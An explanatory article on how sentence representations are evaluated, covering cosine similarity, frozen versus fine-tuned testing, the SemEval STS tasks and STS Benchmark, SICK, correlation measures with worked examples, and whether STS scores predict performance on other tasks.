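# Benchmarks for sentence representations: semantic textual similarity, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0

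## Sentence representations and how benchmarks test them

A sentence representation is the internal encoding a language model builds when it processes a sentence. It may be one list of numbers for the whole sentence or a separate list for every word. Engineers use these encodings to search documents, group similar texts and sort reviews into positive and negative. To compare encodings, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers and an agreed scoring method.

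The simplest representation is the sentence embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that stands for one sentence. A three-word sentence and a thirty-word sentence get lists of the same length, commonly somewhere between 300 numbers and several thousand. No designer picks the numbers. Training sets them, and the hope is that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. "Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

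cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose a toy model with two numbers per sentence gives "A man is playing a guitar" the vector (3, 4) and "Someone is strumming a guitar" the vector (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. If "The senate postponed the vote" gets (4, −3), its cosine with the first sentence is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) doesn't change its cosine with the other vectors, because cosine depends only on direction. Cosine ranges from −1 to 1.

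### One sentence at a time, or two together

A sentence-to-vector encoder turns each sentence into an embedding without access to any other sentence. A cross-encoder takes two texts as a single input, can compare them word by word, and outputs a judgement about the pair, such as a similarity rating, rather than a separate vector for each text. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that dominated many of these benchmarks for a time, works as a cross-encoder when the task involves two sentences.

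*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares two ways of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process every possible pair, nearly 50 million of them, which takes BERT about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT retrained to output embeddings, takes about five seconds to compute 10,000 vectors and a hundredth of a second to compare them.

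A model that embeds each sentence separately can't compare the two directly, and this sometimes lowers its score. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both kinds of model on 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where a pair is similar only if both the claim and the reasoning match. They scored each model by rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean the model and the raters ordered the pairs identically. When the training data covered all three topics, the cross-encoder scored 74.8 and the embeddings 74.1. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the cross-encoder scored 57.2 and the embeddings 50.7. They explain that a cross-encoder can line up the words of two unfamiliar arguments, while an encoder that handles one sentence at a time has to map an unfamiliar argument to the right point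 in the embedding space with nothing to compare it to.

### Testing frozen vectors

In a frozen evaluation, the researcher keeps the model's weights fixed and tests its representations with at most a small classifier on top.

The most direct test requires no training. Researchers take pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity of meaning (semantic textual similarity, or STS, on a scale from 0 to 5), compute the cosine between the two vectors in each pair, and measure how well the cosines correlate with the ratings. This takes little compute and is close to how search engines use embeddings. It also assumes that the cosine is the right way to measure similarity between vectors, and that assumption can change the results a lot. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, tested nine encoders this way before and after normalising the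 vectors, which means shifting and rescaling each position so that all positions have the same average and spread, then setting every vector to length one. Normalising raised the correlation for averaged GloVe vectors (GloVe is a 2014 set of ready-made vectors for single words) from 0.41 to 0.62 and shrank the gap between the best and worst encoders from 29 points to 9. Most of the complex encoders' apparent advantage over plain averaging disappeared after a rescaling that any downstream system could learn.

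The other frozen test trains a small classifier on the vectors. This is the main method of SentEval, a toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) released because research groups were using their own pipelines on small datasets, where minor differences in set-up could change the outcome. In its film-review task, for example, one item is the sentence "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one", with the label "negative". The encoder turns about 11,000 such sentences into vectors, and a logistic regression learns one weight for each position in the vector, so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The score is the accuracy on sentences that the classifier did not train on. For tasks with two sentences, the classifier gets both vectors, u and v, along with their position-by-position difference |u − v| and product u∗v. SentEval requires a function that returns one vector per sentence,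 which excludes cross-encoders.

The *SentEval* documentation lists 17 downstream tasks (practical uses of the vectors). They include sentiment, question types, paraphrase, matching captions to images, and natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Five of the 17, the STS sets from 2012 to 2016, use only the cosine, so SentEval contains both kinds of frozen test.

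*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018) gives the usual argument for keeping the classifier small. If only a complex classifier can extract some piece of information, it is doubtful that the vector captured it, since the classifier may have reconstructed it from something else. Eger and colleagues are less convinced, because in practice people would put stronger models on top, and because logistic regression tends to favour long vectors, whose extra dimensions make the classes easier to separate. When they compared encoders with vectors of equal size, some well-known ones had little or no advantage over averaged word vectors.

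Which representation is better can depend on which of the two frozen tests is used. Reimers and Gurevych compared averaged GloVe vectors with the average of BERT's output vectors. Under the cosine, across seven similarity datasets, GloVe scored 61.3 and BERT 54.8. Under SentEval's classifier, across seven tasks, BERT scored 84.9 and GloVe 81.5. In their explanation, the cosine treats every position in the vector equally, while the classifier, a logistic regression, can give useful positions more weight and useless ones less. BERT's averaged vectors evidently contained useful information, but not in a form that the cosine could use.

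A good SentEval score also doesn't show what information the vector contains. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote in *What you can cram into a single vector* that researchers poorly understood what sentence embeddings capture. They built probing tasks, in which a classifier tries to recover one simple property, such as sentence length, from the vector. Eger and colleagues used published results for 11 encoders and found that scores on the sentence length probe correlated most strongly with downstream scores (0.83), while scores on the probe for which words a sentence contains hardly correlated with them (0.04). This result alone would suggest that the downstream tasks reward superficial features, but the best predictor seems to depend on which encoders are compared. Conneau and colleagues had found that the word probe was the best predictor across more than 40 combinations of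 encoder and training.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

In fine-tuning, the researcher continues to train all of the model's weights on examples of the task being tested, and the model may be a cross-encoder, which processes both sentences together. The score therefore reflects the combined effect of the model's initial representation, what it learned from the task's training data, and any benefit from using a cross-encoder.

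The results Reimers and Gurevych report on the STS Benchmark, a standard set of rated sentence pairs, make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the components. All scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

| System | Trained on the benchmark's own pairs | Sentences processed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BERT's output vectors | No | Separately | 46.4 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | No | Separately | 58.0 |
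| Sentence-BERT, trained on NLI data | No | Separately | 77.0 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on NLI data, then on the benchmark | Yes | Separately | 85.4 |
| BERT as a cross-encoder, same two rounds of training | Yes | Together | 88.3 |

Training on the benchmark's own pairs raised Sentence-BERT's score by about eight points without any change in its architecture, and switching to a cross-encoder added three more. Someone who compared only the scores of 77.0 and 88.3 could easily attribute the whole difference to better modeling of sentence meaning.

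Fine-tuning can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) compared BERT with ELMo, an older pretrained model, both frozen and fine-tuned. On SICK-E, an entailment dataset, ELMo beat BERT by 86.3 to 84.8 when both were frozen, but BERT beat ELMo by 85.8 to 83.3 when both were fine-tuned. On a paraphrase dataset, BERT led by 2 points frozen and 10 points fine-tuned. Their frozen set-up placed fairly large task-specific networks on top of the representations, so it is more generous than SentEval's. They suspect that fine-tuning suits BERT on these sentence-pair tasks because its original training included judging whether one sentence follows another, though they say the architecture may matter too.

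In a side experiment, they trained simple classifiers on each layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning. The classifiers did better at every layer afterwards, so fine-tuning had changed the representation itself. A fine-tuned score therefore describes the model after training on the task, whereas a frozen score describes the vectors it produced beforehand.

Fine-tuning is the right test for someone who wants the most accurate paraphrase detector, and Reimers and Gurevych themselves recommend fine-tuning BERT over using their embeddings for new classification tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) opened its benchmark to any architecture because the best systems for inference and question answering relied on comparing sentences directly, and a test for single vectors would have excluded them. But a table that mixes the two kinds of score can mislead readers. On NLP-progress' *Semantic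 textual similarity*, a public page that tracks results, a fine-tuned combination of several large models has 93.0 on paraphrase detection, a few rows above a frozen encoder with 76.2, and nothing in the column shows that the numbers came from different tests.

### Test sets, hidden labels and leaderboards

Whichever method they use, researchers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model or the classifier on the training set and use the development (or validation) set to choose between versions, for instance between two learning rates. They compute the final score on the test set, which should play no part in the earlier steps, because a team that picks its best version by test score will overestimate its performance. The STS Benchmark has 5,749 training pairs, 1,500 development pairs and 1,379 test pairs.

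Many benchmarks go further and publish the test sentences without their labels. Teams upload their systems' predictions to a website, which scores them and ranks the submissions on a public leaderboard. GLUE did this for four of its nine datasets, whose labels had never been public, and limited users to two submissions a day, since a team with unlimited attempts could slowly tune its system to the hidden labels. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public rankings with final ones in over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where the final ranking came from data that organisers used only once, and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting.

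A clean test set supports a precise but limited conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out formally. The score is the average error of a model f over the n test items, each with an input x and a correct label y:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. This average is a good estimate of the model's expected error on new items if the test items are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Hiding the test labels helps keep the test data independent of the model, but it doesn't fix a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. If a word happens to give away the label in the training data, it will probably do so in the test data too.

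### From a score to a claim about understanding

People usually take a benchmark score to show more than expected error. *Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) describes, and then argues against, the standard interpretation of similarity tests, that a higher correlation with human ratings indicates "a better embedding model". GLUE's full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, also suggests that the benchmark measures understanding. The claims to examine are therefore that a higher score shows a better representation and that it shows more understanding of language.

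Nobody can observe understanding directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls such things constructs, the social scientists' term for abstractions that researchers have to infer from what they can observe, with the help of assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing of interest. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

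Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. They write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. The same STS score can therefore support one inference well and another poorly. Only modest assumptions are needed to infer that a model's vectors will order news headlines roughly as people would. Inferring that the model understands sentences better also requires assuming that the ratings track meaning and not just overlap of topic, that no surface cue gives the answers away, and that the chosen sentences are a fair sample of language. Researchers then have to look for evidence for each assumption and narrow the claim where evidence is lacking.

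Disagreements about benchmarks are often disagreements about which ability they measure. For example, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established language-understanding benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The paper argues that these tasks do not just test some other ability, since abstraction sensitive to meaning is a necessary part of much that people call reasoning, and that more plausibly at least some of the established benchmarks lack construct validity. Scores alone cannot show whether they do, so finding out takes experiments on the benchmarks themselves.

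The cases below start with frozen vectors and the STS tasks, where the claims are narrowest. They then cover whether an STS score predicts anything else. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 come next because they compare whole fine-tuned models and prompt the strongest claims about understanding. Comparisons with human scores and the rules that turn scores into rankings follow. MTEB, the suite now used for text embeddings, comes last because it tests frozen vectors again, on a far larger scale.

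## The semantic textual similarity tasks and the STS Benchmark

Most of the similarity scores in the previous section come from the STS tasks, which began as a contest at SemEval, a series of workshops where research teams build systems for the same language task and the organisers score them on the same unseen data. In *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) asked teams to predict how similar in meaning people would judge two sentences to be. Thirty-five teams entered 88 runs, and the organisers repeated the contest every year until 2017.

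The organisers of the STS tasks wanted a common task for components that researchers had so far tested separately, such as programs that work out which sense of a word applies, rather than a way to grade sentence embeddings. They hoped that good similarity systems would help with translation, summarisation and question answering. Two older tasks were similar. Paraphrase detection requires a yes-or-no answer, and textual entailment (the older name for natural language inference) depends on the order of the sentences, since a car is a vehicle but a vehicle need not be a car. STS uses a graded score that is the same whichever sentence comes first.

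Suitable sentence pairs were hard to find. Nearly all randomly paired sentences are unrelated, and the best existing set of rated sentence pairs had 65 items. The organisers therefore reused pairs from other projects: news paraphrases, descriptions of the same short video, machine translations next to human ones, and dictionary definitions. They sampled many of these by string similarity, a measure of how much of the spelling two sentences share, so that the pairs would cover the whole range from unrelated to equivalent. As a result, most STS pairs share much of their wording, so they are not representative of sentence pairs in general. In 2016 the organisers chose about half of their candidate pairs with word vectors instead, to find sentences that are close in meaning but differ in wording.

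### The scale from 0 to 5

Every point on the scale has a definition. The organisers used the example pairs below to explain the scale, and *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) reprints them.

| Score | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly the same; only unimportant details differ | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
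| 3 | Roughly the same; something important differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
| 2 | Different meanings with some shared details | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Different meanings on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
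| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

The GLUE paper, which reuses this data for one of its tasks, mistakenly gives the scale as 1 to 5, omitting the category for unrelated sentences.

The line between scores of 3 and 4 depends on which details a rater considers important. When the organisers added Spanish in 2014, they merged the two scores because they thought the distinction too subjective to explain in new instructions. *SemEval-2016 Task 1* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2016) defines equivalence by what a reasonable person would take the sentences to mean, so the ratings also depend on general world knowledge. Raters see the two sentences without surrounding text.

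### How the ratings were made

In 2012 the organisers first rated 200 pairs themselves. Any two organisers' ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.87, and each organiser's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.87 to 0.89. They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. After a qualifying test on six examples, workers rated five pairs at a time for 20 US cents. Each batch contained one pair that the organisers had already rated, and they discarded the work of anyone whose ratings correlated with theirs at less than 0.5. Five workers rated every pair on a scale of whole numbers, and the average of their ratings became the official score, usually called the gold score, which can therefore be a fraction such as 1.8.

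Agreement between raters varied a lot with the kind of text. The organisers measured it by correlating each rater's scores with the average of the others' and then averaging the results. *SEM 2013 shared task* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2013) reported 85.0% for news headlines but 65.8% for machine translations, some of which were hard to understand. *SemEval-2014 Task 10* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2014) reported 83.6% for image descriptions, 79.4% for headlines and 58.6% for posts from discussion forums.

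Getting usable ratings also depended on the choice of raters, not just on a clear scale and a good example for each point. In 2013 the organisers had used a different service, CrowdFlower, which at that time recruited workers through Mechanical Turk. CrowdFlower then stopped doing so, and when the organisers tried it again for 2014 with the same templates, agreement was 22.8%, compared with 73.6% on Mechanical Turk.

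The organizers of the 2015 STS task collected ratings for 8,500 English sentence pairs and kept 3,000, partly based on how well the raters agreed. This filtering makes the gold scores more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the sentences whose meaning is most open to dispute, which makes the test easier than ordinary text would be.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

A system can give its similarity scores on any scale, since the organisers only measure how well those scores correlate with the gold scores. Their measure is the Pearson correlation. For n pairs with gold scores x and system scores y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

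r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It equals 1 when the points (x, y) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is close to 0 when there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation uses only the order. You replace every score by its rank and compute Pearson on the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i.

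The five pairs below are invented, as are the scores of the two systems.

| Pair | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat slept on the stove" and "Parliament raised the fuel tax" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "A boy is kicking a football" and "Fans are queuing for the cup final" | 1 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| "A woman is riding a horse on the beach" and "A woman is walking a dog on the beach" | 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
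| "The factory will close in May with the loss of 300 jobs" and "The factory will close in May" | 3 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| "A man is slicing a ripe tomato" and "A man is slicing a tomato" | 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The human scores average 2, so their deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of these add up to 10. System A's scores average 0.60, with deviations of −0.10, −0.09, −0.08, −0.07 and 0.34. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.90, and the squares of A's deviations add up to 0.145, so its Pearson correlation is 0.90 / √(10 × 0.145) ≈ 0.75. For System B, whose scores average 0.50, the products add up to 1.89 and the squares to 0.3802, so r = 1.89 / √3.802 ≈ 0.97.

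Spearman correlation reverses the ranking. System A puts all five pairs in the right order, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. System B swaps the second and third pairs, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

System A scores the cat and the fuel tax almost as high as the two factory sentences, then jumps by 0.41 for the tomatoes. Pearson falls because no straight line fits these scores well, while Spearman ignores the size of the gaps. The two scores that System B swaps differ by only 0.02, so Pearson hardly changes, but Spearman falls by the same amount whether swapped scores are 0.02 or 0.20 apart. A search engine that only has to return the nearest ten documents could do well with System A. A program that flags every pair above a fixed threshold as a duplicate would do better with System B, unless the threshold fell in System A's one wide gap.

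The organisers preferred Pearson because it accounts for differences in value, though in both 2013 and 2014 they called the evaluation of STS an open issue. Later work on embeddings, including Reimers and Gurevych's, often reports Spearman, and the two are easy to mix up in a table. Averaged GloVe vectors score 40.6 on the STS Benchmark in Cer and colleagues' paper, which uses Pearson, and 58.0 in Reimers and Gurevych's, which uses Spearman. The 17-point gap doesn't show an improvement, and some of it may come from different versions of the vectors or different text cleaning.

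In 2012 the organisers first pooled the pairs from all five datasets and computed a single correlation. The best run scored 0.82 and a simple word-overlap baseline 0.31. Contestants objected that the pooled figure didn't match the results on the separate datasets, so the organisers added two alternatives. The first, an average of the five separate correlations weighted by dataset size, gave the best run 0.68 and the baseline 0.44. The second rescaled each system's output to fit the gold scores of each dataset before pooling. Random guessing scored 0.59 under this method, because the rescaling gives every system the average rating of each dataset, and knowing which datasets have more similar pairs raises the pooled correlation a lot. From 2013 the organisers used the weighted average.

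### Selecting the STS Benchmark

Each contest had new test sentences, so the scores from different years weren't comparable. DKPro, the system that won in 2012 with a weighted average of 0.68, got 0.57 when the organisers ran it on the 2013 data. In *STS benchmark*, a February 2017 message to the contest's mailing list, Agirre (2017) announced a fixed selection of the English data from all six years. A contestant, Ergun Biçici, replied with the best English results by year: 0.62 in 2013, 0.76 in 2014, 0.80 in 2015 and 0.78 in 2016. The scores rose and then fell because the sentences changed as well as the systems.

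The STS Benchmark has 8,628 pairs of three kinds.

| Kind of text | Where the pairs come from | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Paraphrased news sentences, headlines, news summaries | 3,299 | 500 | 500 |
| Captions | Descriptions of videos and images | 2,000 | 625 | 625 |
| Forums | Discussion posts, answers on question-and-answer sites | 450 | 375 | 254 |
| Total | | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 |

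Agirre explained that the organisers had limited the number of genres to reduce variability. The dictionary definitions, machine translations, tweets and plagiarised student answers went into a separate companion dataset. A high score on the benchmark is therefore evidence of how well a model handles short, mostly concrete English sentences from captions, news and a few forums. The forum pairs in the three splits come from different contests and different kinds of site, so a model can't do well on them just by learning the patterns of one website. The news and caption pairs mostly come from the same sources in all three splits.

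The organisers placed few limits on training. When one contestant complained that the benchmark had too few sentences to learn word vectors from, Agirre replied that vectors trained on outside text were allowed. Cer and colleagues permit any data except ratings of the test pairs. Because training data can differ between systems, a better score can come from a better model or from more data.

### The 2017 contest

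The last contest attracted 31 teams. The main ranking averaged results on Arabic, Spanish and English pairs and on pairs that mixed English with one of the other languages. ECNU, a team that combined seven models, won with an average Pearson correlation of 0.73. On the English pairs alone, RTV (0.855), DT Team (0.854) and ECNU (0.852) finished almost level.

The baseline represented each sentence as a vector with a 1 for every word in it and a 0 for every other word, and took the cosine between the two vectors. This measures only word overlap, with no information about word order or synonyms, yet it scored 0.73 on the English pairs, compared with 0.855 for the winning system. The baseline scored this well partly because of how the pairs were chosen.

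The top systems also needed both sentences at once, so they were not sentence embeddings. Three of ECNU's seven models used hand-designed features such as shared word sequences, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and word-by-word alignments. On the new benchmark's test set, ECNU scored 81.0, and BIT, which relied mainly on how informative the shared words are, scored 80.9. HCTI, whose network embedded each sentence separately and then compared the two embeddings with further trained layers, scored 78.4. InferSent, the best of the sentence-embedding baselines, scored 75.8. Cer and colleagues saw substantial room for improvement.

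About 80% of the scores from the leading English systems fell within one point of the human score. The organisers also picked out pairs that even good systems scored inaccurately, and four of them follow, with the range of scores from five top systems.

| Pair | People | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" | 1.8 | 3.2 to 5.0 |
| "A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap" and "A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap" | 3.0 | 4.0 to 4.8, and one at 0.1 |
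| "There is a young girl" and "There is a young boy with the woman" | 1.0 | 1.9 to 3.9 |
| "There is a cook preparing food" and "A cook is making food" | 5.0 | 3.7 to 4.5 |

The canoe sentences contain the same content words, so a method that adds up word vectors gives them nearly the same embedding, and only the word order shows who is carrying whom. In the second pair, the systems mostly missed the negation. The organisers attribute the error in the third pair to "with the woman" pulling the representation of "boy" towards "girl". In all three pairs, the systems missed parts of the meaning that a list of the words doesn't capture. They could still correlate at 0.85 overall because a correlation averages over all the pairs, and most pairs don't depend on word order or negation.

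### SICK

Another SemEval task had been designed to test those things directly. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) built the dataset SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) from image and video captions. They removed names, dates and idioms, then rewrote each sentence in set ways. "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became "A sea turtle is hunting for food" (similar meaning), "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish" (contradiction) and "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea" (same words, different meaning). They combined the sentences into 9,840 pairs. Ten people rated each pair for relatedness, this time on a scale from 1 to 5, and chose an entailment label. Peters and colleagues used the entailment half, SICK-E, to compare frozen and fine-tuned models.

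Relatedness is a looser notion than similarity. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not very similar. In SICK's test set, 653 of the 712 contradictory pairs have average relatedness ratings in the bands from 3 to 5. The pair "The young boys are playing outdoors and the man is smiling nearby" and "There is no boy playing outdoors and there is no man smiling" got 3.6. A model could therefore match these ratings closely and still be unable to tell a statement from its denial.

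ECNU also won the relatedness task, which was ranked by Pearson correlation, with a score of 0.828 against 0.63 for word overlap. The Meaning Factory, a team whose system used logic to combine word meanings, scored 0.827. It would have won under Spearman correlation, with 0.772 to ECNU's 0.769.

The way the dataset was built left patterns that systems could exploit. One team found that checking for negative words alone picked out 86.4% of the contradictions, because the rewriting rule for contradictions often inserted a "not". The Meaning Factory entered an unofficial run that used the order of the sentence ID numbers and scored 0.842, above every official entry. Marelli and colleagues report these results themselves and say that future versions should control for such patterns.

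### Arabic, Spanish, Turkish and news articles

The test data of the 2017 contest is still used as a multilingual dataset called STS17. It has 250 sentence pairs for each of six tracks: Arabic, Spanish and English on their own, and English paired with Arabic, Spanish or Turkish. Almost all of the pairs were originally English captions. Translators translated each sentence without seeing its partner, and the organisers kept the scores that workers had given to the English originals. The Arabic gold scores are therefore judgements about English sentences, and any shade of meaning that changed in translation counts against the system.

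The best Pearson correlations were 0.86 for Spanish, 0.77 for Turkish with English and 0.75 for Arabic. The best team got only 0.34 on one Spanish–English set, which paired English sentences with their translations, many by machine. More than half of these pairs had a gold score of 5, so there was little variation for a system to predict, which partly explains the low correlation. The organisers suggested that another measure might suit this data better.

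STS22, a multilingual dataset from a 2022 SemEval task, compares whole news articles instead of sentences. Its scores partly reflect how models handle long texts, so any average that combines them with sentence scores should carry a warning.

### Scores after 2017

Pretrained models replaced the hand-built systems within about two years. The fine-tuned BERT cross-encoder that Reimers and Gurevych tested reached a Spearman correlation of 0.883 on the STS Benchmark, and larger fine-tuned models have since passed 0.90 on GLUE's copy of the test. The improvement looks much smaller on the English pairs of the 2017 contest, where the winner had a Pearson correlation of 0.855. ODESIA, a leaderboard at the Spanish university UNED, lists 0.866 for RoBERTa large (a successor to BERT), 0.843 for a basic BERT and 0.836 for DistilBERT (a compressed BERT). With only 250 pairs, the margin of error around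 the winner's score runs from about 0.82 to 0.88, which covers all three models.

On the STS Benchmark's 1,379 test pairs, the margin of error is narrower, roughly 1.5 points in either direction at a score of 88. Two systems tend to do badly on the same pairs, so a test that compares them pair by pair can detect smaller differences. Even so, a half-point lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one system is better. In the first contest, too, the best and second-best runs were statistically indistinguishable.

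The organisers treated the agreement between one rater and the others as an upper bound for systems, but this bound is too low. A system's target is the average of five ratings, which is steadier than any one person's, so a system can agree with the average better than a typical rater does. The score of 88.3 is already above the rater agreement of 83.6% for image descriptions and 79.4% for headlines. If each rating is a true value plus random error, and the errors of different raters are independent and equally large, then agreement of 83.6% implies that a perfect system would correlate at about 0.97 with the average of five, and 79.4% implies about 0.96. For forum posts, where agreement is 58.6%, the limit would be about 0.90. A model that scores in the low 90s has only a few points left to gain, and part of the remaining gap is due to noise in the ratings.

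Researchers still use the benchmark. Hugging Face's *STSBenchmark* page lists its test split as a task in MTEB. In *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity*, a survey of work from 2021 to mid-2025, Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy (2026) credit recent models with remarkable accuracy but say that similarity scores are still often unreliable. For example, they say mainstream models score "Kevin is allergic to pollen" and "Kevin suffers from hay fever" too low because the sentences share so few words. (A strict rater might give that pair a 4, since a pollen allergy can also cause asthma.) The complaint is similar to the 2017 one about cooks preparing and making food. A benchmark whose pairs mostly share vocabulary will not show much of this weakness, even if models score highly on it.

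## Whether similarity scores predict performance on other tasks

The STS organisers hoped that good similarity systems would also help with practical tasks. Researchers can test this by ranking the same models by STS score and by their results on a practical task, then computing the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The closer the correlation is to 1, the better the STS score works as a guide to choosing a model for that task.

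### Fourteen systems and three tasks

Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had published a check of whether Pearson correlation, the contests' official measure, predicts performance on other tasks. They distrusted it partly because very different patterns can produce the same value. They illustrated this with Anscombe's quartet, four small invented datasets that all have r = 0.816, including one where a single outlier creates the whole correlation and one where all the points but one lie on a straight line. When they re-ranked the 88 runs of the 2012 contest by Spearman instead of Pearson correlation, a run moved 6.6 places on average and one moved 21.

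The main experiment compared how 14 similarity systems scored on the 2012 STS data, under 16 measures, with how they performed on three tasks. In text reuse, a system sorts 95 short answers about computer science into four classes, from near copy of a Wikipedia article to not plagiarised. The other two tasks use articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose journalists had linked them to related ones. In one, a system decides whether two articles are related, and in the other it picks a related article out of a set. The table gives the rank correlation between the systems' order on STS and their order on each task.

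| Measure applied to the STS data | Text reuse | Related or not | Finding the related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| nDCG | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| F1 on pairs rated below 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| F1 on pairs rated above 3.5 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

nDCG comes from research on search engines. It sorts the pairs by the system's score and adds up the human ratings, dividing the rating at each position i after the first by log₂ i, so that mistakes near the top cost more. It then divides the sum by the best possible sum. If a system's order gives human ratings of 5, 0 and 4, the sum is 5 + 0/1 + 4/1.585 = 7.52. The ideal order gives 5 + 4/1 + 0 = 9, so nDCG is 0.84. F1 needs a yes-or-no decision, hence the cut-offs. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the pairs the system marked as low people also rated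 low, and how many of the low pairs the system found.

Pearson and Spearman correlation did not help in choosing a system here. One system did best on all three tasks, but no STS measure ranked it first. Performance on each task was a good predictor of performance on the others, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.91, even though one task was in English and the other two were in German.

With only 14 systems, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The −0.33 therefore shows only that Pearson gave no help in choosing systems, not that it leads to bad choices. The good figures for F1 on low pairs are among the best from 16 measures, so they are probably partly due to luck. Oddly, F1 on high pairs did worst on text reuse, a task about spotting copies.

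Reimers and colleagues concluded that no single measure suits every use, and they proposed choosing one to fit the application. The choice depends on whether the program compares a text with one other text or with many, whether it uses all the scores, the top few or those above a threshold, and whether it needs the score itself, a rank or a category. For a search engine that returns the ten best matches, they recommended nDCG over the top ten. Pearson correlation suits a program that uses the value of every score. They left testing this scheme to future work.

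### Six models, then sixty-seven

Most of the 2016 systems were not sentence embeddings. Wang and colleagues asked the same question about embeddings in *Just Rank*, which begins by comparing six of them. SST2 and MR are sentiment tasks on film reviews, in which a small classifier is trained on the frozen embeddings. Ranks are in brackets, and the last two columns compare the STS and SST2 ranks.

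| Model | STS Benchmark | SST2 | MR | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 47.95 (4) | 79.52 (6) | 77.54 (5) | −2 | 4 |
| InferSent | 70.94 (3) | 83.91 (3) | 77.61 (4) | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-cls | 20.29 (6) | 86.99 (1) | 80.99 (1) | 5 | 25 |
| BERT-avg | 47.29 (5) | 85.17 (2) | 80.05 (2) | 3 | 9 |
| BERT-flow | 71.76 (2) | 80.67 (4) | 77.01 (6) | −2 | 4 |
| BERT-whitening | 71.79 (1) | 80.23 (5) | 77.96 (3) | −4 | 16 |

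BERT-cls is the vector BERT computes for a marker at the start of the input, and BERT-avg is the average of all BERT's output vectors. BERT-flow and BERT-whitening transform averaged vectors to spread them more evenly in all directions.

The squared differences add up to 58, so for six models

ρ = 1 − 6 × 58 / (6 × 35) = 1 − 348/210 ≈ −0.66

For MR, the squared rank differences add up to 56 and ρ is −0.60, so in this table a better STS score tends to go with a worse sentiment score.

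The correlation of −0.66 is unreliable. Two random orderings of six items produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. Dropping BERT-cls alone changes −0.66 to −0.40. Four of the six rows are different readouts of the same network, so the table is closer to three models than to six.
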